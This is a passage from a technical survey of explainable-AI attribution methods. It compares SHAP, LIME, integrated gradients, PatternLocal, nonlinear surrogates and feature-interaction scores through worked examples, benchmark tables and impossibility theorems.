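Let s and d be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. No model can predict s from x₂ alone better than by guessing the mean. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. With both features, the error is zero. For a patient with s = 1 and d = 2, the model outputs 3 − 2 = 1. The table shows the scores for this patient, with the mean as the baseline.

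| Method | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes (gradient, or raw LIME before standardizing) | 1 | −1 |
| Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP with background data | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, conditional option | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Pattern (Haufe et al., 2014) scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The output s does not vary with x₂, so x₂ scores zero. Each feature's score is the same for every patient. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ a score closer to zero than the other versions of SHAP do, but not exactly zero, because learning x₂ after x₁ changes the expected output from 1.5 to 1.

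### Should the suppressor score zero?

Haufe and colleagues argue that, at least for most purposes, a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this condition the statistical association property. Without it, people can misread explanations. If age is unrelated to a disease but gets a high score, a doctor might reject a good model or wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease. Such a score would also mislead a researcher looking for causes. A high score for a protected attribute such as gender would look like discrimination, even if the model used gender only to remove its influence from another feature.

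Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how widespread the problem is. In their version, the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂ times that of x₁. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both options of SHAP give x₂ a non-zero score whenever c is not zero. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which is a mistake for a linear model, but this conclusion survives the correction.)

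In one plotted example, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than the informative feature's. But weights depend on units, and the suppressor's typical contribution here is only about half the informative feature's.

Removal tests can't determine which attribution is right. Removing x₂ makes the model less accurate, so a high score for x₂ passes the test.

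The main argument for giving x₂ a nonzero score is that the model uses it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes SHAP with background data as "true to the model" because it credits only the features that the model uses. A score of zero would hide this dependence. If a clerk entered the wrong date of birth and x₂ came out as 0, the output for this patient would jump from 1 to 3. A developer who trusted the zero and retrained the model without x₂ would raise its error from 0 to 0.5. Although x₂ on its own is unrelated to the target, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a suppressor does depend on the target once x₁ is known.

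Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing x₂". Editing the recorded value while leaving x₁ alone changes the output. But when the patient actually gets older, blood pressure rises by the same amount as x₂, so the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they write that intervening on the suppressor in a similar example would not affect the model's output.

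| Question about the patient | Answer for x₂ |
|---|---|
| Does the model need this input? | Yes |
| Is this feature, by itself, a sign of the disease? | No |
| Would editing only the recorded value change the output? | Yes, by −1 per unit |
| Would the output change if the patient were older? | No |

Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can answer every question. They say most existing methods aim to find the features a model uses, which a developer needs to know when deciding which inputs to drop. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that neither SHAP with background data nor conditional SHAP is right in general, and that the choice should depend on the application.

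The association property has a more serious problem on nonlinear tasks. In an exclusive-or whose four input combinations are equally common, neither feature on its own is associated with the label, so the property would require a score of zero for both features, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues restricted their analysis to a linear task and say that the field still needs clear definitions of importance for more complex tasks.

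### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues adapted the Pattern method to nonlinear models and called the result PatternLocal. It starts with any local linear surrogate, such as LIME's, with coefficients w. It then runs the surrogate on the training data, which gives each training example a prediction ỹ = w · x, and weights the examples by their closeness to the explained input. The score of feature j is

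aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a small penalty. LIME's coefficient describes how the output changes with the feature, while this score describes how the feature varies along with the output. The method uses the surrogate's prediction instead of the true label because the label would explain the task and not the model.

Their main example is an exclusive-or with a suppressor:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

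The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Differentiating with respect to each feature gives the slopes

w₁ = s₂, w₂ = s₁, w₃ = s₁ − s₂

so the gradient gives the suppressor a score of zero only when s₁ = s₂. But the three slopes always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The noise d enters x₁ with a plus sign, x₂ with a minus sign and x₃ with a plus sign, so the covariance of x₃ with the surrogate's prediction is

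Var(d) × (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0

PatternLocal therefore gives x₃ a score of zero and gives x₁ and x₂ scores proportional to w₁ and w₂. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance, and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method weights the data toward the explained input, which changes the covariances. In a very small neighborhood, the features vary almost independently, so each feature's covariance with ỹ is proportional to its own slope, and PatternLocal returns the surrogate's slopes, including the suppressor's. Choosing the kernel width is therefore a dilemma for PatternLocal, as it is for LIME. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, with all variances equal to 1 and a bell-shaped kernel, the suppressor gets none of the attribution if the kernel is infinitely wide, 10% at a width of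 1, and 25% as the width approaches zero.

The example also departs from the association property. Strictly applied, that property would give x₁ and x₂ scores of zero too, because neither is informative about the label by itself. Together they are informative, and x₃ only helps to clean up that information. A definition of importance for nonlinear tasks would have to account for such groups of features.

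#### Benchmark results

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the four XAI-TRIS image tasks, leaving out the multiplicative one. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the exclusive-or and on the moved and rotated figures. But on moved figures with smoothed noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors and sometimes did worse. When they added suppressors to the exclusive-or images by gradually replacing plain noise with smoothed noise, every method except PatternLocal got worse.

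Two details make these results less impressive. The researchers tuned the settings by comparing explanations of validation images with the correct answer, which a real user doesn't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and plain gradients and DeepLIFT had none. Also, in the example images, PatternLocal's advantage was clearest on plain noise, which contains no suppressors, so removing suppressors can't fully explain its success.

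The second benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the distance the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The second is the noise mass, which here is the share of attribution outside the lesions.

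| | Distance, all scores | Noise mass, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Noise mass, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

When all scores count, PatternLocal barely improves on LIME and does worse than the edge detector. Gjølbye and colleagues consider it more realistic to compare only the high scores, because users look mainly at the strongest regions. In that comparison PatternLocal comes closest to the lesions, but integrated gradients has a lower average noise mass, although this figure varies greatly from image to image. These results do not support the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

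PatternLocal also needs training data near the explained input. Each feature must mean the same thing in every example, which is true of columns in a table but not of pixels in ordinary photographs.

### Explanations as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, ignore the data and judge explanations only by how well they imitate the model. In their framework, an explanation is the linear model g that comes closest to the model f on a chosen set of altered inputs. They show that eight methods fit this framework and differ only in how they alter the input and in what g has to match.

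| Method | How it alters the input x | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to every feature | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Adds noise whose spread shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a simplified LIME) | Adds random noise to every feature | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Multiplies x by a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Input-times-gradient | Multiplies x by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
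| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with more weight on small changes | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature to zero | Change in output |

For integrated gradients, let t be the random multiplier of each feature. The slope of f(tx) with respect to feature i's multiplier is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at tx. The linear model has a single coefficient to fit all these slopes, and the value with the smallest average squared error is their mean. This mean is xᵢ times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between zero and x, which is the integrated-gradients score with a zero baseline.

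"LIME" in this table means the version with on-or-off features, not the library's tabular explainer. The framework excludes DeepLIFT, and with it DeepExplainer, because their scores depend on a network's internal layout. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) still uses the framework to explain why methods disagree about the same prediction.

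#### The model-recovery test

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that returns f whenever f is itself simple enough to be one of the candidates for g. On a linear model with continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion because they return the model's weights. The other five methods don't, because they return each weight times the feature's value. An experiment with linear regression on life-expectancy data confirmed this.

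For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that add noise, or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. But the test assumes that a user wants slopes. The refused loan applicant who asks where the −5 came from needs contributions, which the methods that fail the test compute correctly.

A second example shows a weakness of switching features on and off. Suppose we explain f = sin(wx) at x = 1, with w = π or w = 2π. The output is zero both at x = 1 and at x = 0, where the feature is off. The on-or-off versions of LIME and KernelSHAP use only these two outputs, so they can't distinguish the two models from each other or from a model that always outputs zero.

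#### No free lunch

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits f in one neighborhood of x, its worst error in some other neighborhood of x is at least D.

The proof uses the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least D, because even the best linear model has an error of D somewhere. The straight line from x to this input is then a neighborhood in which the explanation fails.

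For the curve a² between −2 and 2, the best linear approximation is the constant 2, which is off by 2 at both ends and in the middle, so D = 2. The tangent at a = 1 is 2a − 1. It matches the curve at a = 1, but at a = −2 it predicts −5 instead of 4, an error of 9.

The theorem is easy to overstate, because the second neighborhood may include inputs that nobody cares about. If f is linear, D is zero and the theorem imposes no constraint. Some methods can still be better than others, since the user's choice of neighborhood and error measure determines the best linear explanation.

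When explanations are tested by altering features, the type of alteration largely determines which method does best. Han and colleagues trained networks on the life-expectancy data and on applications for home-equity credit. They altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a small change counting in the explanation's favor. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Altering the top-ranked features gave consistent results.

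### What complete scores cannot reveal

SHAP did better than LIME in most of the earlier tests on nonlinear models, and completeness is one of its main attractions. But many users want to know how the output would change if a feature changed a little, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that completeness is of little help with that question.

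A one-feature example shows why. Let x be income in tens of thousands of dollars, and consider two models that a ReLU network could easily compute:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 2)

B(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 both models output 1, and at a baseline of zero both output 0. Integrated gradients and single-baseline SHAP therefore give income a score of 1 in both. But a higher income raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, so an applicant who sees only the score can't tell which model the bank uses. Conversely, a third model could match A for every income above $20,000 but output 5 at the baseline. Income would then score −4, although the third model and A give the same output for this applicant and for anyone with a similar income.

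The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose a user wants to tell apart two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near x, such as rising and falling. The user knows only the attribution. The result requires four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear in a restricted sense: on an additive function, each feature's score depends only on its own term.
- The baseline or background data include values of the feature outside the neighborhood in question but within the range of possible inputs.
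- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near x and are made of linear pieces elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and ordinary ReLU networks meet the last. Then, for any rule that turns scores into a verdict,

(lowest success rate on rising models) + (lowest success rate on falling models) ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½ = 1, which is the most any rule can guarantee. The proof constructs pairs like A and B for any behavior near x and any score.

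The methods here satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can learn from their scores. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The result is also a worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and tested whether the scores could be used to infer if raising the feature would raise the output, or if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated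 gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The experiment on direction is unnecessarily harsh on SHAP because it treats a higher score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. That rule would fail even on the linear loan model, where the refused applicant's income has a slope of +3 but a contribution of −9 relative to the average applicant. If the baseline is each feature's minimum, a linear model's contributions have the same signs as its slopes. Integrated gradients generally did better with that baseline than with zeros, but its results were still often close to guessing, so misread signs do not fully explain the poor results.

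### What this means for SHAP and LIME

In the known-answer tests, SHAP leads at dividing up a prediction relative to background data, but that lead does not carry over to predicting the effect of a small change. Models A and B have only one feature, so they are additive, and Carmichael and Scheirer found SHAP almost perfect on additive curves. SHAP's score for both models is exactly the feature's contribution, but it is useless as advice to the applicant.

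The ranking can even reverse on questions about small changes. LIME beat SHAP on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tabular tasks, and the theorem doesn't apply to LIME because LIME doesn't satisfy completeness. But their version of LIME drew its samples close to the explained input, which the library doesn't do by default, so the result doesn't support using LIME the way most people run it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a firmer guarantee for gradients, which always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the gradient exists and the change is small enough. How small depends on the model, and a gradient at one point gives no information about the next kink. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use a different test, under which an explanation is informative if it narrows down which functions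 the model could plausibly be computing. By that test, a gradient is uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. Both become informative only under further assumptions about the model.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a question about a specific change by running the model on the changed input. One extra query at x = 4 answers the applicant's question, because A outputs 2 there and B outputs 0.

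They also calculate how many queries it takes to detect whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the output's slope never exceeds L, and the user wants to detect a response of at least ε when the feature changes by up to δ. The limit on the slope matters because a narrow spike could otherwise hide between the queries. With n random values of the feature, the chance of detecting a response is at least

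1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a response that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially if several features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%. That is still far fewer than a single KernelSHAP explanation can take.

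Queries show only how the model responds to edited inputs. In the blood pressure example, they would show that the output depends on the recorded age, but not that age is unrelated to the disease. They also don't divide a prediction among the input features. The refused applicant can find out what income would have secured the loan, but not how much of the −5 to attribute to debt.

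## Do nonlinear surrogates and interaction scores solve the problem?

Researchers have tried two kinds of repair. The first still approximates the model near the input, as LIME does, but changes where the samples lie or what sort of surrogate is fitted. The second adds scores for pairs or groups of features, because one score per feature cannot describe an interaction. The modified surrogates approximate models more closely, but most of the papers measure only that, and a close approximation can still produce wrong scores. Interaction scores can distinguish exclusive-or from a linear model, but there are so many possible interactions that methods for large inputs have to assume few of them matter.

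### Sampling around the input

With a narrow kernel, LIME gives most of its samples almost no weight. For tabular data, the s-LIME method of Gaudel and colleagues instead draws every sample from a normal distribution centered on the input and weights them all equally. As the distribution narrows, the coefficients approach the model's gradient.

For smooth functions, this removes the width dilemma. When f = ab and all 20 features equal 1, s-LIME gives a and b an average slope of 1 at any width. With n samples and a curve of width σ, the typical error of a noise feature's coefficient is σ/√n. With 1,000 samples and a width of 0.1, the 18 noise features together receive about 2% of the attribution, compared with the 72% calculated earlier for LIME.

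Gaudel and colleagues also checked whether each method finds the features that a model uses. For a logistic regression trained on data about reoffending, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52%. On diabetes data, s-LIME again found all of them and LIME found 88%. But a linear classifier is an easy case for s-LIME, because the gradient is zero for every unused feature, so any method that recovers the gradient will identify the used ones. On decision trees trained on the same data, the two methods did about equally well. For neural networks, Gaudel and colleagues had no list of used features and could report only how well the surrogate fits. On the reoffending data, R² rose from 0.31 with LIME to 0.79 with s-LIME.

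The user still has to choose a width. For one deep network, the best width ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three inputs. Gaudel and colleagues recommend the width with the highest R², which in their tests also tended to find the most used features.

A narrow s-LIME also has the gradient's weaknesses. If it explained the logits in Katakam's tests and multiplied its coefficients by the inputs, it would score about the same as input-times-gradient, beating LIME on both nonlinear tasks but trailing SHAP on all three tasks. It is undefined for text, since a word can't be partly deleted.

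*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) addresses a related problem with on-or-off features. Suppose LIME multiplies a copy's weight by 0.018 for each feature that the copy switches off. With 20 features, 5,000 random copies then have a combined weight of about 0.007, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit. One version of GLIME draws copies in proportion to their weights, which here means switching off each feature with a probability of 1.8%, and then weights all copies equally. With unlimited samples and no penalty, this version gives the same result as LIME, but *GLIME* reports that it needs far fewer samples to become stable. Other versions draw continuous samples around the input. The reported gains are in stability and local fidelity, which measure how consistent the explanations are and how closely the surrogate imitates the model, not whether the attributions match known ones.

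The method in *Locally Invariant Explanations* fits one linear surrogate across several neighborhoods. If a feature's slope is positive in one neighborhood and negative in another, the method tends to drop the feature. If the signs agree, it keeps the smaller slope. Its explanations of similar inputs were much more consistent than LIME's, with about the same fidelity. This conservative rule is suitable for advising an applicant on what to change, but it could drop both features of an exclusive-or.

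### Replacing the straight line

HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. It samples from a ball around the input, with distances distributed to match LIME's kernel. It then fits a sum of hinge functions, max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), which bend at t. The sum can include products of hinge functions to represent interactions.

The paper also tests LEMON, which samples from the same ball as HF-LIME but fits a linear model, so we can separate the effect of the sampling from that of the nonlinear surrogate. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Changing where the samples were drawn therefore reduced the error more than making the surrogate nonlinear. The table shows the average error in predicting a neural network's probabilities.

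| Data | Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Wine | default | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Credit | default | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Breast cancer | default | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |

The hinges gave no advantage in the narrow neighborhood, where the network is nearly linear, and did worse than a line on the breast cancer data. LIME had an error of 0.985, while a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. The test samples lie around the input, but LIME by default fits its line around the training mean.

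All these numbers measure imitation. To get feature scores, the paper treats each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and aggregates the coefficients that involve the same feature. If aggregating means adding, this rule fails on the simplest possible model, f = x. With a bend at zero, the hinges reproduce it exactly:

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The coefficients are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so even a surrogate that matches the function perfectly gives the only feature a score of zero. For |x|, both coefficients are 1, so the score is 2 everywhere, although |x| decreases when x is negative and increases when x is positive.

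Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use neural decision trees as surrogates. A neural decision tree replaces each yes-or-no split of an ordinary tree with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that gradient descent can fine-tune the splits. On California house prices, the tree surrogate's R² was 0.960, compared with 0.297 for a linear one, but on Ames house prices the linear surrogate did better, with 0.865 against 0.713.

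The trees also made explanations less repeatable. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained the same handwritten digits several times with new random samples, the average cosine similarity between explanations was 0.980 for the linear surrogate and 0.816 for the neural tree. They suggest that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user cannot know which run produced it. They did not compare the scores with known attributions. In their mathematical analysis, the explanation is the surrogate's gradient, which is again a slope at one point, but on a smoothed copy of the model.

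A third option is to search for a formula. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) implements SLIME, a method unrelated to s-LIME that fits a formula to real data points near the input and to random samples around it. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates candidate formulas, favoring short and accurate ones. On eight datasets, with five inputs from each, the formulas generally imitated a neural network better than LIME did.

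The comparison favors SLIME because LIME ran with its default settings and the test samples again lay close to the input. Nor were the formulas always accurate. On the California data, three of the five had a negative R², meaning that a constant would have fitted better. The shortest of the five was

−0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅

with an R² of −0.17. The most accurate had an R² of 0.81, but it used five features and three reciprocals, which makes it much harder to read.

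Formula search passed a test with a known answer elsewhere in the paper, though without LIME-style local fitting. A network trained on the heat equation should compute sin(3.142x) × e^(−1.974t), and the search returned sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t). That network had only two inputs, and its training included the equation itself. The number of candidate formulas grows combinatorially with the number of inputs, so the result may not carry over to a table with 20 features.

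Even an exact formula would not determine a unique score for each feature. The term 1.43x₀/x₅ depends on both features, and SHAP and integrated gradients can divide such a term between them differently. But a reader can see from the formula that the two features interact.

### Scores for pairs of features

The pairwise Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, measures how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. For features i and j among M features, it is

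I_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

S and v have the same meaning as in the Shapley formula, except that S now leaves out both i and j. The weights sum to 1. With two features, the only group S is the empty one, so the index is

I = v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

For the product ab at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the interaction score is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, which is the entire output. For exclusive-or at (1, 1), it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Adding noise features would not change these results.

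| Function and input | Reference | SHAP score of a | SHAP score of b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab at (2, 3) | zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exclusive-or at (1, 1) | zero | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Exclusive-or at (1, 1) | background data | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 − a/2 − b/2 at (1, 1) | background data | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Loan logit, 3a − 2b at (1, 4) | zero | 3 | −8 | 0 |
| Loan probability at (1, 4) | zero | 0.23 | −0.72 | −0.45 |

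The third and fourth rows are the pair of models that SHAP scores alone could not tell apart. The interaction column separates them.

The last two rows show that computing interactions for a classifier's probabilities instead of its logits may make saturation look like a real combination of features.

The index also depends on the baseline. For exclusive-or at (1, 0) with a zero baseline, b already has its baseline value, so the index is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, even though the model is an exclusive-or. With the background data instead, the index is 0.5.

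### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, find interactions by applying integrated gradients twice. A feature's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of all the features, so a second application measures how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, this gives

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

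The method is called Integrated Hessians because it integrates the second derivatives. A feature's score with itself, Γ_ii, has an extra term for the first derivative and represents its main effect. All the entries sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

For exclusive-or at (1, 1), the second derivative is −2 and αβ averages ¼, so the interaction is −0.5 in each order, and each main effect is +0.5. In a network that Janizek and colleagues trained on exclusive-or, integrated gradients gave both features zero whether both were on or both were off. Integrated Hessians gave an interaction of −5.48 when both were on and 0 when both were off.

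However, the main effects are easy to misread. For ab at (2, 3), all four entries are 1.5, so half of the output of 6 counts as main effects, even though neither feature has an effect alone. The Shapley interaction index instead assigns all 6 to the pair.

The formula also fails on ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation. This requires no retraining, but the scores then describe a slightly different network.

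They tested Integrated Hessians on constructed data with ten features and 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians did as well as two Shapley-based indexes and better than the faster approximations on all five kinds of interaction, which included products and minimums. It also needed much less computation than the Shapley methods. With 500 features, even approximating the Shapley interaction index by sampling would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs.

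Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), object to using such differences as attributions. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a film review's score by 3 on their own, but by only 4 together. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, so an explanation would show a positive number for two negative words. The calculation is correct, but a reader could easily think the pair made the review more favorable.

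Their method, Archipelago, detects interactions and scores them in separate steps. For each pair of features, it computes the same four-way difference twice, once with the other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. It squares the two results and averages them, then merges overlapping pairs into groups. Each group's score is the change in output when only that group takes its actual values. For the two insults, the score is −4. For exclusive-or at (1, 1), Archipelago would detect the pair but give it a score of zero, so a user needs to see both the detection result and the score.

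On four constructed functions of 40 features, Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every other pair. The Shapley interaction index did so on only one function and was close to random on the rest. Tsang and colleagues chose functions that suit the two settings Archipelago checks, such as one with a condition that holds only when 20 features all have their actual values. Any two of those features interact only when the other 18 are present. Their exact Shapley index would be 2/19, or about 0.11, and pairs that don't interact would get zero, so the index probably did poorly because it was estimated from too few groups of features.

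The number of model runs Archipelago needs grows with the square of the number of features. To limit the runs to this number, it assumes that no interaction of more than three features requires a mixture of actual and baseline values.

### Fewer, larger groups

Features can also interact in groups larger than pairs. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million possible groups. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, used NSHAP, a method that scores every group, to explain why a random forest predicted that a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient would survive. It took 30 minutes and returned 2,516 coefficients. Age and hypertension together added 7.8 percentage points to the predicted chance of survival, but age, hypertension, diabetes and race together subtracted 9.

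Their own method, iSHAP, puts each feature in exactly one group. It chooses the groups that minimize

(f(x) − Σ v(S))² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group)

where v(S) is the effect of group S relative to the average prediction. The first term is large when interacting features are in different groups, and the second discourages large groups. A statistical test on each pair first rules out groupings without significant interactions. Finally, iSHAP computes Shapley values with whole groups as the players.

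For the same patient, SHAP gave age a score of +28.1 points and hypertension +7.1, which suggests that high blood pressure helped. iSHAP grouped age, hypertension and diabetes and gave the group +28.8, of which 18.6 came from their interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that hypertension and diabetes are less dangerous for this patient than for the mostly older patients in the data. Since the forest's output was a probability, some of this interaction could also come from saturation. The iSHAP explanation took less than a second.

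Xu and colleagues also tested how well the explanations predict the model's outputs on new inputs. They made each new input by taking every feature at random from one of two real inputs. They then added up the corresponding contributions from the two explanations and compared the sum with the model's output. On the Credit data, iSHAP reached an R² of about 0.9, while SHAP, LIME and NSHAP reached 0.6 to 0.7. All four were nearly perfect on linear models.

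That is another test of imitation. The paper also tests the methods on random functions whose groups of interacting features are known. iSHAP recovered these groups more accurately than NSHAP did, but this test does not check whether the scores for the groups are right.

iSHAP puts each feature in only one group, so it cannot score overlapping interactions separately. In Katakam's interaction task, the class scores contain x₀x₁, x₃x₄, x₀x₃ and x₁x₄. A network with centered logits would use all four products for every class, so iSHAP could fully separate their effects from the rest only by putting all four features into one group. That group's score would not show which features are multiplied together. The exact version of iSHAP can also handle only about 32 features within an hour, though a faster approximate version can handle hundreds.

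### Assuming that few interactions matter

Language models have far more possible interactions to check. A 1,000-word text has about 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions have a large effect and that each involves only a few words.

SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of parity terms. Each term belongs to a group of words and switches between +1 and −1 depending on whether the text contains an even or odd number of them. Exclusive-or is especially simple in this form:

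a + b − 2ab = ½ − ½(−1)^(a + b)

It is a constant plus a single term for the pair. Kang and colleagues choose which combinations of words to hide so that each measurement is a sum of many terms. If only one term in a sum is large, hiding further combinations flips its sign in a pattern that shows which words it contains. The patterns come from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals in a similar way. With the paper's settings, this takes roughly 38,000 model runs for 1,000 words.

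In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies them as a double negative. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods with one score per feature. The interactions it found also matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering questions in the HotpotQA dataset. This comparison is closer to a test against a known answer, but the marked sentences show what the task requires, and the model might have answered from other evidence.

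*ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX because it also assumes that an important interaction usually comes with important effects from smaller groups of the same features. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It reconstructs outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods with one score per feature.

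The product ab fits this assumption because its parity form includes a term for each feature and one for the pair. Exclusive-or has only the pair term, so it does not fit. When the masks are random, splitting on either feature alone leaves the average output at ½ in both branches, so the first split does not reduce the error of a tree that chooses one split at a time. ProxySPEX could therefore miss a pure exclusive-or that SPEX would find.

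## How can a user tell that an explanation has failed?

A real model has no reference attribution to compare an explanation with, but a user can still test what the explanation implies about the model's outputs. The six checks below are ordered roughly from least to most computation, and only the last requires training a new model.

The example throughout is f = ab + c, with independent standard normal features. The model outputs 5 at the input (2, 2, 1) and 0 at the all-zero baseline. LIME runs on raw features with its default kernel width, 1.30 for three features.

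| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | 2 | 2 | 1 | no meaning |
| LIME coefficient | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 | no meaning |
| Input-times-gradient | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients, SHAP | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A user who saw only the LIME row would conclude that c has the largest effect near this input, when a and b each have twice its effect.

### Fit on fresh samples near the input

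LIME reports an R² with each explanation (0.77 here). In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) average R² over the test cases and treat the result as LIME's fidelity. But R² measures how well the linear surrogate fits LIME's own weighted samples, whose center lies only 37% of the way from the training mean to the input.

A better test is to draw new samples around the input and compare the model's outputs with the surrogate's. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature, R² falls to −0.44, so a constant would predict the model's outputs better than LIME's line. The spread of the test samples should match the changes the user cares about. *Green LIME* instead weights the test errors with the same kernel and width used for the explanation, so a kernel that is too wide also makes the test less local.

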